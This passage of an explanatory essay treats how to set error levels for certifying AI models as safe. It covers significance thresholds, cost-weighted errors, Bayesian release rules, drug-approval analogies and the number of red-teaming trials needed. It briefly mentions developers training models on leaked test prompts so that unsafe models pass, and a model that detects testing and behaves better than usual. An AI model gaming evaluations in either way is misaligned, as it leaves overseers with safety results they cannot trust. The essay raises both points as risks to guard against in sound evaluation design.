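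The objection about two-sided tests matters for certification, where the test is one-sided and the null hypothesis covers every harm rate above the limit. A model exactly at a 1 percent limit has a 5 percent chance of completing 299 runs without harm, while a model with a harm rate of 0.2 percent has a 55 percent chance. That record is therefore 11 times more probable for the safer model than for the model at the limit, and 20 times more probable for a model that never does harm. Both ratios are much stronger evidence than a Bayes factor of 3, although the p-value is the same. A p-value usually includes the probability of stronger results that didn't occur, but here it includes none because no result is stronger than zero harms.

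Benjamin and colleagues also argue from false positives, with the same arithmetic that gives the share of certified models that are unsafe. If researchers test one real effect for every ten that don't exist, and tests have 80 percent power, 38 percent of significant findings are false at the 5 percent level and 6 percent at the 0.5 percent level. Lakens and colleagues reply that nobody knows the odds that a tested effect is real. The one-to-ten figure comes from 73 psychology studies, and it isn't clear whether to use the odds for a whole science, one discipline or one researcher. Machete also doubts that anyone can measure the odds, but plots the share of false findings for several values and finds that a stricter level reduces it, even after allowing for the loss of power.

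Crane (2017), in *Why "Redefining Statistical Significance" Will Not Improve Reproducibility*, makes a more damaging objection based on *p-hacking*, the practice of trying different analyses until one is significant. If 15 percent of all p-values come from p-hacking, tightening the significance level from 5 to 0.5 percent reduces the share of false findings only from 75 to 71 percent. If 5 percent of p-values do, the share falls from 57 to 44 percent. These figures assume that everyone who p-hacks to reach the 5 percent level would also reach the 0.5 percent level, which seems too pessimistic because the stricter level is harder to reach by p-hacking.

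The same problem can arise in safety testing. Suppose that half of the submitted models are unsafe, the test has 80 percent power, and one unsafe model in ten passes at any level because its developer trained it on the test prompts. Lowering δ from 5 to 0.5 percent then reduces the unsafe share of certified models from 15 to 12 percent. Without the leaked prompts, the share would fall from 6 to 0.6 percent. A tester in this position should keep the prompts secret before trying to lower δ.

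In a large project that repeated psychology experiments, just under half of the findings with p-values below 0.5 percent replicated (23 of 47), compared with about a quarter of those between 0.5 and 5 percent (11 of 45). Lakens and colleagues point out that this difference has a p-value of 1.5 percent, so it is only suggestive by the standard of Benjamin and colleagues. P-hacking may also explain some of the difference, because p-hacked results tend to cluster just under 5 percent.

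A stricter level needs more data. Lakens and colleagues calculate that keeping 80 percent power at the 0.5 percent level takes 70 percent more participants in a two-sided test and 88 percent more in a one-sided one. They worry that researchers would have less money to repeat earlier studies and would rely even more on easily recruited students and online volunteers instead of people with rare conditions.

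The increase is similar in a safety test. The table gives the approximate number of runs a tester needs to enforce a 1 percent harm limit while passing a model with a 0.2 percent harm rate at least 80 percent of the time.

| Permitted error (δ) | Where people use or propose it | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Chittepu and colleagues' chatbot test | 390 |
| 5% | Fisher's level and many AI papers | 630 |
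| 2.5% | Drug approval, for each trial | 720 |
| 1% | The stricter standard in some AI papers | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | Benjamin and colleagues' proposal | 1,090 |
| 0.00003% | Discoveries in particle physics | 3,400 |

Moving from 5 to 0.5 percent takes about 73 percent more runs, and even the physicists' level takes only about five times as many runs as Fisher's. For an automated test, more runs may only mean running a computer for longer, so the worry about scarce participants hardly applies. It applies more when human experts must label the outputs, or when the test is a trial of whether a model helps people do something dangerous.

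### Justifying each level

Lakens and colleagues ask researchers to choose a level for each study instead of adopting a new default, to give their reasons before collecting data, and to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". Reviewers could then judge the choice before anyone knows the result. The level might go up as well as down. In animal research, for example, a stricter level means using more animals, and researchers should weigh that against the harm of a false positive. Ideally, they say, researchers would use decision theory to set the level by comparing benefits and drawbacks. They quote Fisher, who wrote in 1956 that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for all circumstances.

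People allowed to justify their own level may pick a convenient one. Choosing the level before the test helps, but a developer has usually tried the model privately by then. A developer who has already seen about five harms per thousand runs knows that a 10 percent level would probably suit them better than 5 percent, and can prepare an argument for it. Lakens and colleagues rely on outside reviewers to catch weak arguments, so using their approach in certification requires a reviewer who can refuse the developer's choice.

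The other worry is effort. Benjamin and colleagues defend a new default partly because it is simple, fits how researchers already work, and could win acceptance quickly. They agree that the level should depend on the prior odds, the number of hypotheses and the relative harm of the two errors. So the two groups largely agree about what an ideal researcher would do, but differ over whether ordinary researchers will do it. A good default matters most for those who won't. It also gives reviewers a point of comparison, since a developer who wants 10 percent has to explain why the usual 5 percent is too strict.

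### Dropping thresholds

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2018), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, think both proposals are wrong to keep a cut-off. They would let researchers report p-values but not compare them with one. Readers and editors would weigh the p-value alongside earlier evidence, data quality, the plausibility of the mechanism, and real-world costs and benefits.

Their main complaint is about the usual null hypothesis, that an effect is exactly zero and the study has no systematic error. This is almost never true in the social and biomedical sciences, so researchers learn little by rejecting it. The objection to assuming a zero effect doesn't apply to a safety test, because a harm rate above 1 percent is plausible and worth ruling out. But systematic error is still a concern, since a small p-value may only mean that the test prompts were easier than real ones or that the judge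 missed some harms.

They also object that a cut-off makes people treat similar results as opposites. With 1,000 runs, a 1 percent limit and a δ of 5 percent, a model with four harms passes and one with five fails, although the evidence about them is nearly the same. People also misread the numbers. McShane and colleagues cite a study in which psychologists saw a result with a p-value of 1 percent and six false statements about what it meant. Only 6 of the 30 who taught statistics recognised all six as false. Buyers of AI systems could easily make a similar mistake and read a δ of 5 percent as a 5 percent chance that a certified model is unsafe.

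Defenders of thresholds reply that editors need a clear threshold to restrain their own biases. McShane and colleagues answer that a p-value already depends on many choices about which data to include and how to analyse them, and that editors make many other judgements without a threshold. Holmberg, writing for nurses, blames misuse more than the p-value itself, and would keep it as a first safeguard against being fooled by chance, but agrees that results with p-values of 4.8 and 5.2 percent should be treated much the same.

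Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) took the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* comment signed by more than 800 researchers. They wanted scientists to abandon statistical significance and discuss the range of values compatible with their data. An editorial in an American Statistical Association journal made a similar call the same year. The association's president then appointed a task force, which reported in 2021 that p-values and significance tests are still useful when applied properly. It said that thresholds help when someone has to act, and that whoever sets one should consider the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. Machete (2026) objected that giving up thresholds would undermine both Fisher's tests and those of Neyman and Pearson, and leave people to make decisions with confidence intervals and improvised rules.

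A decision based on a confidence interval still depends on a threshold. As Cousins explains, rejecting a hypothesis at a given level is equivalent to finding that the matching interval excludes it. A developer who releases a model whenever the 95 percent upper limit on its harm rate is below 1 percent is in effect running a test at the 5 percent level.

### Publishing a finding and releasing a model

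Most of this dispute is about what scientists should publish. They can report an uncertain result, state how uncertain it is, and leave the question open for years. But a developer has to decide whether to release a model, and waiting is also a decision, because people go without the model's benefits in the meantime.

For decisions of this kind by regulators and businesses, McShane and colleagues prefer a calculation of costs and benefits to a statistical threshold that ignores the context. Their example is a firm that sends customers a costly offer only when it expects to make a profit. This rule also has a cut-off, but it applies to expected profit. A developer could likewise release a model whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. In practice, this rule would imply a maximum acceptable number of harms in the test, and any such maximum gives a model at the harm limit some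 chance of passing. The developer has therefore chosen a δ, even if nobody calculates it.

On release decisions, McShane and colleagues largely agree with Lakens and colleagues, since both want the consequences to determine the cut-off. The task force gives similar advice. A fixed convention is harder to justify here than in publishing, because the harm from releasing a bad model varies so much from one use to another. The case for a convention is strongest where developers would otherwise set their own levels and nobody has the expertise to check their reasons.

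The argument for reporting evidence on a scale also still holds, because the people who need the evidence often face different decisions. A hospital and a game studio could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same test of the same model. A certificate at 5 percent alone doesn't help either of them much, but the number of runs and harms lets each apply its own limit and level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that laboratories publish upper limits on harm rates, which they can calculate from data they already have.

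Staged release makes the decision more gradual. After 299 clean runs, a developer can be 95 percent confident only that the harm rate is below 1 percent, so it might open the model to a small group and monitor what happens. If 10,000 monitored uses produce no harm, the upper limit falls to about 0.03 percent, and these uses come from real people instead of a test set. Each stage still needs a yes-or-no decision, but a mistake at an early stage affects fewer people, so the developer can accept a larger δ there and a smaller one before the full release. An unsafe model has to pass every stage to reach everyone, which makes a false certification at the last stage less likely if each stage uses fresh data.

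This works only for harms that the developer can notice and stop in time. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and starting with a small group of users protects little against a harm that one user could do to millions of people.

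## Setting the level from the costs of the two errors

If the cut-off should depend on the consequences, someone has to quantify them. The simplest way is to assign a cost to each of the two errors. They can then choose, before the test, the δ with the lowest expected cost.

*How to Choose the Level of Significance* (Kim, 2016) gives the example of a business analyst who tests whether a project is profitable, when good and bad projects are equally likely. At a 5 percent significance level, the test misses 25 percent of profitable projects, and at a 25 percent level it misses only 5 percent. If approving a bad project costs 100 and missing a good one costs 20, the expected loss is 5 at the 5 percent level and 13 at the 25 percent level. If the two costs are swapped, the 25 percent level has the lower expected loss, 5 compared with 13.

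For a safety test, the *loss ratio*, L, is the cost of a false certification divided by the cost of a false refusal. The best δ is the one that minimises

Lδ + β.

This treats safe and unsafe models as equally likely before the test. If they aren't, the weight on δ becomes L times the prior odds O.

The idea dates back to at least 1960, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a test that makes the two errors equally probable. Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley then showed that anyone who ranks pairs of error rates consistently must trade one error for the other at a constant rate. If cutting δ from 20 to 19 percent is worth a rise of three percentage points in β, so is cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. Jerome Cornfield (1966) interpreted this rate as the relative cost of the errors. In his 1975 textbook, Morris DeGroot called minimising the weighted sum "more reasonable" than fixing one error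 and minimising the other.

According to Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, medical researchers hardly used this approach until recently. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, proposed it as a replacement for the 5 percent level in every field. Maier and Lakens (2022) wrote a practical guide for psychologists.

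### The best level for a normal test

When the test result follows a normal distribution, a short formula gives the best level. The tester needs two reference models, an unsafe one at the harm limit and a safe one that ought to pass. Let Z be the test result measured from the harm limit in standard errors, with higher values meaning safer. Z then averages 0 for the unsafe model and θ for the safe one. A larger θ means the test separates the two models better, and θ grows with the square root of the sample size.

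The tester certifies the model if Z is above a cut-off c. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the two error probabilities are

δ = Φ(−c) and β = Φ(c − θ).

Raising c a little lowers δ and raises β. This is worthwhile as long as L times the fall in δ is larger than the rise in β. The best cut-off is where the two are equal, which happens when a result of exactly c is L times as probable for the safe model as for the unsafe one. For normal distributions that ratio is exp(cθ − θ²/2). Setting it equal to L gives c = ln(L)/θ + θ/2, and therefore

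δ = Φ(−ln(L)/θ − θ/2) and β = Φ(ln(L)/θ − θ/2).

When L is 1, the logarithm is zero and both errors equal Φ(−θ/2), which is Arrow's test.

Grieve applies the formula to a trial of a drug for restless legs syndrome, with 64 patients in each group. The trial should detect a difference of 4 points on a symptom scale whose standard deviation is 8, which makes θ about 2.83. If approving a useless drug is three times as bad as rejecting a useful one, the best level is 3.6 percent, and the trial then misses a useful drug 15 percent of the time. The usual level of 2.5 percent would be best for a loss ratio of about 4.7. Using it when the true ratio is 3 raises the expected loss by only about 3 percent, so getting the ratio slightly wrong matters very little.

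### When a false certification is a million times worse

If L is instead 1,000,000 and θ is still 2.83, the formula gives a δ of about 1.5 in ten billion. Only about 1 safe model in 4,000 would then pass, so the tester might as well refuse every model and save the expense of testing.

With θ at 10, which takes 12.5 times as much data, the best δ is about 0.9 in ten billion. That is almost the same level as before, but the test now refuses only about 1 safe model in 7,000. With the same error costs, the extra data has turned a useless test into an excellent one. To choose a sensible level, the tester therefore has to consider how much evidence the test can provide as well as the costs of the errors.

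In between, the best δ is higher, peaking at about 7 in 100 million when θ is about 5.3 and half of the safe models pass. With less data, only an extremely good result justifies release, and such results are rare for any model. With more data, the tester can tell the models apart and doesn't need to accept as much error.

The same thing happens when a tester counts harms. Suppose the tester does 1,000 runs, the harm limit is 1 percent, and a safe reference model has a harm rate of 0.2 percent. A record of four harms is 4.8 times as probable from the safe model as from a model at the limit, and three harms is 24 times as probable. The tester should pass a record if this factor is at least L.

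| Loss ratio (L) | Most harms in 1,000 runs that earn a pass | Chance of passing a model at the limit | Chance of refusing the safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4.8 | 4 | 2.9% | 5% |
| 4.8 to 24 | 3 | 1.0% | 14% |
| 24 to 120 | 2 | 0.27% | 32% |
| 120 to 620 | 1 | 0.05% | 59% |
| 620 to 3,100 | 0 | 0.004% | 86% |
| Above 3,100 | None: refuse every model | 0% | 100% |

At a loss ratio of a million, 1,000 runs can't justify release even if none of them produces harm. With 5,000 runs, the best rule allows up to 16 harms. It passes a model at the limit about twice in 100 million tests and refuses the safe model about 3 percent of the time. These rates hold only if the runs are independent and represent real use.

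### How the best level changes with sample size

Someone who keeps δ fixed as the sample grows is in effect changing their mind about how serious each error is. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (Pericchi and Pereira, 2013) illustrates this with measurements that have a standard deviation of 3 and a mean of −1 under the null hypothesis or 1 under the alternative. A statistician plans for 20 measurements, which gives a Type I error rate of 5 percent and a Type II error rate of 9 percent. The researchers then return with 100 measurements because the extra ones were free.

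If the statistician keeps the 5 percent level, the Type II error falls to about 1 in 4 million. The test will also reject −1 in favour of 1 when the measured average is −0.5, even though −0.5 is three times as far from 1 as from −1. The original plan made sense if a Type I error was about 1.6 times as costly as a Type II error. By Grieve's formula, 5 percent is the best level for 100 measurements only if a Type II error is about 77,000 times as costly as a Type I error. With the original cost ratio, the best level for 100 measurements is 0.033 percent.

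Lakens (2019) gives similar figures for comparing two groups when the two errors are equally serious and the difference worth detecting is half a standard deviation. The best level is 13 percent with 50 people in each group, 5.1 percent with 100, and 0.87 percent with 200. The usual 5 percent level is nearly the best one for groups of 100, but only by coincidence.

A tester who can collect more data can choose the sample size and the level together. In the restless legs trial, with 64 patients per group, the best level gives a cost-weighted average error of 6.5 percent. Grieve calculates that reducing this error to 5 percent would require 78 patients per group and a level of 2.8 percent. The trial would then miss a useful drug 11 percent of the time.

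### Stating the costs

One objection is that nobody knows L. Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, expect that researchers can usually only estimate the payoffs subjectively. Coles, a social psychologist who recommends choosing levels by decision theory, rates a Type I error at 9 and a Type II error at 7 on a ten-point scale. He admits that this is a crude way to measure costs. Such a scale would not work for a catastrophic harm, because its ratings cannot express a ratio of a thousand to one.

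Mudge and colleagues accept that the costs are often unknown. They suggest that the people affected might agree on a rough ratio, such as two to one, and that scientists should otherwise treat the two errors as equally serious. Equal costs may be a fair default in basic research, but they are a poor one for certification because a false certification is often the worse error.

The best-known rough ratio comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who in 1988 suggested a Type II error rate of 20 percent alongside the usual Type I rate of 5 percent, because he considered Type I errors about four times as serious. He hoped researchers would ignore this whenever they had a better basis for choosing. Lakens and Maier (2025), in their software guide *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, take a study with 64 people in each group, which has these same error rates. At a cost ratio of four to one, the level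 that minimises expected cost for that study is 3.3 percent, with a Type II error rate of 25 percent. Cohen's figures make the two errors contribute equally to the expected cost, but the total is slightly higher.

I think the defenders have the better of this argument, although a stranger to the costs will still have to guess.

Choosing a conventional level such as 5 percent still implicitly assumes a loss ratio, because every level is the best one for some ratio. The guess can be rough. In the table above, every loss ratio from 5 to 24 leads to the same pass mark. When Mudge and colleagues re-analysed a comparison of crop yields, changing the cost ratio sixteenfold, from one quarter to four, moved the best level only from 2.8 to 0.66 percent.

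The best δ is never above 1/L, so even a lower limit on L is useful. The bound holds because every record that leads to a pass is at least L times as probable from the safe model as from the unsafe one. Since the safe model passes with probability at most 1, the unsafe one passes with probability at most 1/L. If a tester is sure only that a false certification is at least 100 times as bad as a false refusal, δ should be 1 percent or less.

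The limit is stricter for tests based on the normal distribution. Whatever the amount of data, a level of 5 percent is never best if L is above 3.9, nor is 10 percent if L is above 2.3. Chittepu and colleagues tested chatbots for harmful answers at the 10 percent level, using a normal approximation. That level minimises expected loss only if releasing a harmful chatbot is at most 2.3 times as bad as holding back a safe one, or if unsafe candidates are rare.

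### Choosing the safe model to compare with

The best level also depends on how different the safe reference model is from the unsafe one, and this is a more serious problem. Mudge and colleagues re-analysed a study of 43 men that related gene activity in muscle to aerobic capacity. With equal costs for the two errors, the best level was 0.003 percent if only a very strong relationship mattered, 0.4 percent for a medium one and 5.3 percent for a weaker one. The study's p-value was 0.12 percent, so the result was significant at the second and third levels but not at the first.

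Safety tests are just as sensitive to the choice of reference model. With 1,000 runs, a 1 percent limit and equal costs for the two errors, the best rule allows no harms if the safe reference model never does harm, four if its harm rate is 0.2 percent, and seven if its harm rate is 0.5 percent. The values of δ are then 0.004, 2.9 and 22 percent. A developer who could choose the reference model would say that its good models have a harm rate of about 0.5 percent and get a very lenient test.

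So the tester should choose the reference model before the test. Mudge and colleagues suggest reporting results for small, medium and large differences when there is no good reason to prefer one. Pericchi and Pereira average the errors over a range of possible values, which requires weights much like a prior. The choice matters less when the loss from false certification is large. At a loss ratio of 20, the three reference models give pass marks of zero, three and two harms, and δ is at most 1 percent.

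### Levels above 5 percent

The best level is sometimes far above 5 percent, which worries people who see significance tests as a protection against false claims. Coles finds a best level of 18 percent for a small effect with 100 people in each group. Mudge and colleagues discuss a study of 11 lakes that tested whether tadpole numbers were still lower three years after the removal of introduced trout. The p-value was 14 percent, so the original author found no significant difference. The best levels were between 19 and 32 percent, depending on the size of difference that mattered, and the result is significant at all of them.

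For the smallest difference, though, the two error rates averaged 44 percent even at the best level, barely better than tossing a coin. The lowest-cost rule can still be a bad one, and the level alone doesn't show this. Mudge and colleagues therefore want researchers to report both error rates and their average. A safety certificate should include them too. With 100 runs, a 1 percent limit and equal costs, the best rule passes any model that has no failures. That includes 37 percent of models exactly at the limit, where a buyer might expect 5 percent.

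A high level can still be right. Lakens describes how the German healthcare system decided to cover EMDR, a psychological therapy, on weak evidence. The officials knew the therapy might well not work, but it was cheap, carried almost no risk, and served places such as prisons that had few alternatives. In another of his examples, conservationists had to decide whether a koala population was declining. Missing a decline was so costly that the best level was 100 percent, which means intervening without waiting for a test.

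The same reasoning could justify a lenient test for a chatbot that is occasionally rude, but not for a dangerous model, because the 1/L limit keeps δ below 5 percent whenever L is above 20. In the example with 100 runs, refusing every model has the lowest expected loss once the loss ratio exceeds 2.2.

### Testing at several levels

In *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, Aisbett (2024) doubts that researchers can know enough to find the best level. Aisbett proposes testing at several levels at once and reserving stronger actions for results that pass stricter levels. For example, a company comparing diets for overweight dogs might promote the better one through local vets if the result passes a lenient level, and pay for a wide advertising campaign only if it passes a strict one.

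Aisbett applies this to molnupiravir, a Covid drug that costs $707 per course, compared with $40,000 for a hospital stay. The scheme uses three levels, 25, 5 and 0.1 percent, in a trial with 1,000 patients in each group. If the drug has an even chance of being worthwhile, and reduces the risk of hospitalisation or death by 5 percentage points when it is, the expected cost of errors per patient is $98 at the 25 percent level, $108 at 5 percent and $453 at 0.1 percent. The expected cost is $301 for the three-level scheme and $78 for the best single level, 13 percent. If the drug has only a one-in-ten chance of being worthwhile and a smaller effect, the strictest of the three levels has the lowest expected cost, $30, compared with $175 for the most lenient level and $65 for the scheme.

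The scheme is never the best or the worst option here. Aisbett proves that this always holds when the ratio between the two costs is the same at every level, because the scheme's cost is then a weighted average of the costs at the separate levels. The scheme therefore protects against choosing a very bad level.

Defenders of a single level can point out that the ordinary 5 percent level has a lower cost than the scheme in all eight of Aisbett's Covid scenarios, because the scheme always includes at least one level that suits the situation badly. Aisbett acknowledges that one high-cost level raises the cost of the whole set, and suggests calculating the best level under several reasonable assumptions and using only the smallest and largest of the results.

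A tester who is uncertain about the costs of the two errors still needs only one confidence level. The expected cost is linear in those costs, so the tester can use their averages. Suppose a false certification has a 90% chance of costing the same as a false refusal and a 10% chance of costing 1,000 times as much. The average loss ratio is then about 101, and the best rule for 1,000 runs allows two harms. Someone must still estimate how likely the bad case is.

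Several levels make more sense when the developer has several actions to choose from. In Aisbett's equation for the total cost, each level has its own term, which depends on the extra cost of moving from one action to the next, so each step can have its own loss ratio. If the ratio is 3 for a limited release and 100 for extending it to everyone, then four or fewer harms in 1,000 runs justify the limited release, and two or fewer justify the full one. Aisbett advises against optimising all the levels together, since that requires estimating even more unknown costs, but recommends an informal version in which researchers list the possible actions, estimate what each would cost if it were a mistake, and then assign the levels.

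## Bayesian decision analysis

In the methods so far, the tester chooses δ, or a pass mark that implies one, before the test. A Bayesian tester can instead wait for the results, work out how likely the model is to be unsafe, and take the action with the lower expected loss.

### The posterior-odds rule

Let q be the posterior probability that the model is unsafe. Certifying the model has an expected cost of q times the cost of a false certification. Refusing it has an expected cost of 1 − q times the cost of a false refusal. Certifying is at least as good when the first is no larger than the second. Since L is the ratio of the two costs, this means

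q / (1 − q) ≤ 1/L.

The left-hand side is the posterior odds that the model is unsafe. If a false certification is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the model should pass when those odds are at most 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1 percent.

The tester doesn't have to choose δ under this rule. The posterior odds are the prior odds O multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a model passes when the likelihood ratio of its result is at most 1/(L × O). Take the earlier example of 1,000 runs, with an unsafe model at a 1 percent harm rate and a safe one at 0.2 percent, and suppose L is 10. If half of submitted models are unsafe, the result must be at least 10 times as probable from the safe model as from the unsafe one, so the tester can allow up to three harms. If only one in ten is unsafe, the tester can allow four, and if nine in ten are, only two. The δ values for limits of three, four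 and two harms are 1.0, 2.9 and 0.27 percent, and they follow from the choice of L and O.

When each hypothesis is a single exact harm rate, as here, making the best decision after seeing the test record follows the same rule as planning a test in advance to minimise the weighted sum of the two errors, provided the weights include the prior. The weighted sum is L × O × δ + β. Each record that passes adds L × O times its probability under the unsafe model, and each record that is refused adds its probability under the safe model. The sum is smallest when each record gets the decision that adds less, so a record should pass exactly when its likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O).

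The Bayesian approach is more general because it can spread the prior over all possible harm rates and let the loss grow with the harm. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) describes this for supply-chain experiments at Amazon, where a new policy might raise revenue but also require more investment. The experimenters state how much extra investment they would accept for a given gain in revenue, then launch the policy if its posterior expected loss is lower than that of rolling it back.

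With a loss proportional to the number of harms, the tester doesn't need a harm limit either. Suppose one harm cancels the benefit of 500 uses, and every harm rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before testing. After n runs without harm, the posterior mean harm rate is 1/(n + 2), so release is worthwhile from 498 such runs onward. A proportional loss suits minor harms that add up, but the tester needs a different loss function if the second harm would be much worse than the first, or if the first would leave no survivors.

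### How many clean trials the rule requires

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the posterior-odds rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. It compares an unsafe model with harm rate p to an acceptable one with half that rate, to determine how long a clean record must be to justify release.

The unsafe model produces n clean trials with probability (1 − p)^n, and the acceptable one with probability (1 − p/2)^n. The first divided by the second must be at most 1/(L × O). Taking logarithms gives

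n ≥ ln(L × O) / ln[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)],

which is roughly 2 ln(L × O)/p when p is small. At a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, this comes to 915 clean trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Loss ratio (L), at even prior odds | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
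| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10,000 | 1,829 | 18,407 | 184,193 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,743 | 27,611 | 276,290 |

The number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of the loss ratio but in proportion to 1/p. Making a false certification 10,000 times worse, which raises the loss ratio from 100 to a million, only triples the number of trials, whereas reducing p by a factor of ten requires ten times as many. Severe harms are therefore hard to test for mostly because people want them to be very rare, and at low enough rates the number of trials becomes impractical.

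These figures are the smallest numbers of trials at which a model could pass by causing no harms, and tests this small would work poorly in practice. The acceptable model, with a harm rate of 0.5 percent, has only about a 1 percent chance of completing 915 trials without a harm. To pass it about 80 percent of the time, a tester needs about 5,000 trials and can allow up to 29 harms.

They also assume independent trials. Benchmark prompts often come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a prompt will probably refuse another. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a template, each prompt provides about 0.29 times as much information as an independent one, so matching 915 independent trials would take roughly 3,100 prompts.

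Skilled attackers can produce much stronger evidence from far fewer trials. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, and three independent failures are enough for a loss ratio of 100. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, twelve failures are needed. The paper's rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a model known to have the dangerous capability, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better than that reference model did.

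### Drug approval and the cost of delay

The most detailed use of this approach comes from drug regulation. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) chose the significance level and trial size together to minimise expected harm to patients. Rejecting a good drug for a fatal disease does great harm, so they expected the usual 2.5 percent level to be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others.

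In the model, N is the number of people with the disease, n is the number of patients in each half of the trial, c₁ is the harm to one person from taking a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ is the harm to one person from going without a good drug.

| | During the trial | After a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is useless | n × c₁, because half the participants take it | N × c₁, if the regulator approves it |
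| The drug works | n × γ × N × c₂, because everyone waits longer for it | N × c₂, if the regulator rejects it |

The constant γ sets the loss from delay. They set it to 0.00004, so each extra patient per arm adds 0.004 percent of the loss from rejecting a good drug. They assumed that the drug had an even chance of working and that, if it worked, it would improve the measured outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation.

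They set c₂ to the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), calculated from US figures on deaths and disability. They calculated c₁ in the same way for the side effects of medical treatment in general, which gave 0.07. In the notation used here, L is c₁/c₂, which is about 0.1 for pancreatic cancer and 1.4 for prostate cancer.

| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients per arm | Best significance level |
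|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. Both versions cover 25 of the most lethal diseases.

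Much of the difference between the two cancers' best levels comes from delay. If the pancreatic trial had as many patients as the prostate trial, its best level would be about 5 percent. By the formulas in the 2015 version, the larger trial would reduce the expected cost of wrong decisions by about 1.6 percent of the cost of rejecting a good drug, but the extra waiting would add about 2.8 percent, so the smaller trial is better even though it leads to more mistakes.

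So harmful delay can justify a looser level, but only when a false approval isn't much worse than a false rejection. At a loss ratio of 100, the best level in the same model is 0.06 percent with 2,414 patients per arm and 0.12 percent with 1,027. With 288 patients per arm, it falls to 0.007 percent, and the trial rejects 99 percent of good drugs. When a false approval would be very bad and there is no time for a proper test, it is right to refuse nearly everything. A developer in a hurry therefore can't use the pancreatic cancer result to argue for a lenient test of a dangerous model.

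Delay also matters less for most AI tests, because a thousand automated runs may take only hours, but it matters more when a trial with human participants takes months or when people urgently need the model.

Later work on cancer trials used survival data and assumed each drug had a 35 percent chance of working. For a trial in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, the best design has 104 patients and a significance level of 47.5 percent, whereas the real trial had 400 patients and a level of 5 percent. The best level for one trial in advanced prostate cancer is 20.4 percent, more than twenty times the best level of 0.9 percent for one in early-stage prostate cancer, so a single level for all prostate cancer trials would not suit both groups of patients.

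### Weak points in the drug analysis

Some of the assumptions are questionable. The 2015 version sets the loss from rejecting a good drug equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would cure it, although the assumed improvement is small. If a good pancreatic cancer drug removed only a tenth of the disease's burden, the best level for a trial of the same size would be about 8 percent. The later cancer work partly fixes this by assuming that a good drug extends life by 30 percent of the patient's expected survival.

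The side-effect cost is also the same for every drug, and the results depend on that cost. In the cancer model, if useless drugs had no side effects, the best design would approve most drugs after very little testing. High significance levels could also encourage companies to develop marginal treatments, which would change the share of submitted drugs that work.

Montazerhodjat and Lo criticise the even prior. They call it inefficient to ignore what the regulator knows about similar drugs, and possibly unethical when patients are dying. But the best level is very sensitive to the prior. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50 to 60 percent raises the best level from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. With the trial size held at 1,027 per arm, the level would rise only to about 33 percent. The rest of the increase comes from the optimal trial being smaller, since delaying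 a more promising drug does more expected harm.

None of this justifies using 2.5 percent for every disease. According to the 2015 calculations, that level with 90 percent power would be the best design for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is less than half the severity of prostate cancer. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the conclusion that the level should vary a lot between diseases doesn't depend on them.

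### When to keep testing

A tester who isn't ready to certify or refuse a model can often test it more. Decision theorists compare this option with deciding now by calculating the *value of information*, which is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing more data. More testing is worthwhile if this value is larger than the cost of the test plus the loss from any delay.

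Suppose L is 100, half of submitted models are unsafe, and the two reference models have harm rates of 1 and 0.2 percent. Without testing, the best action is to refuse every model, which is a mistake half the time. If one false refusal counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.5. The table shows how testing reduces this loss when the tester uses the best pass mark for each number of runs.

| Runs | Most harms that earn a pass | Expected cost of a wrong decision | Value of the last 1,000 runs |
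|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse every model | 0.50 | – |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 17 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

If each batch of 1,000 runs costs 0.02, a tester who fixes the number of runs in advance should do 3,000, because a fourth batch would be worth only half its cost. Looking only one batch ahead can be a mistake, because the second batch is worth slightly more than the first. At a cost of 0.21 per batch, the first batch alone is worth less than it costs, but the first two together are worth 0.44 and cost 0.42.

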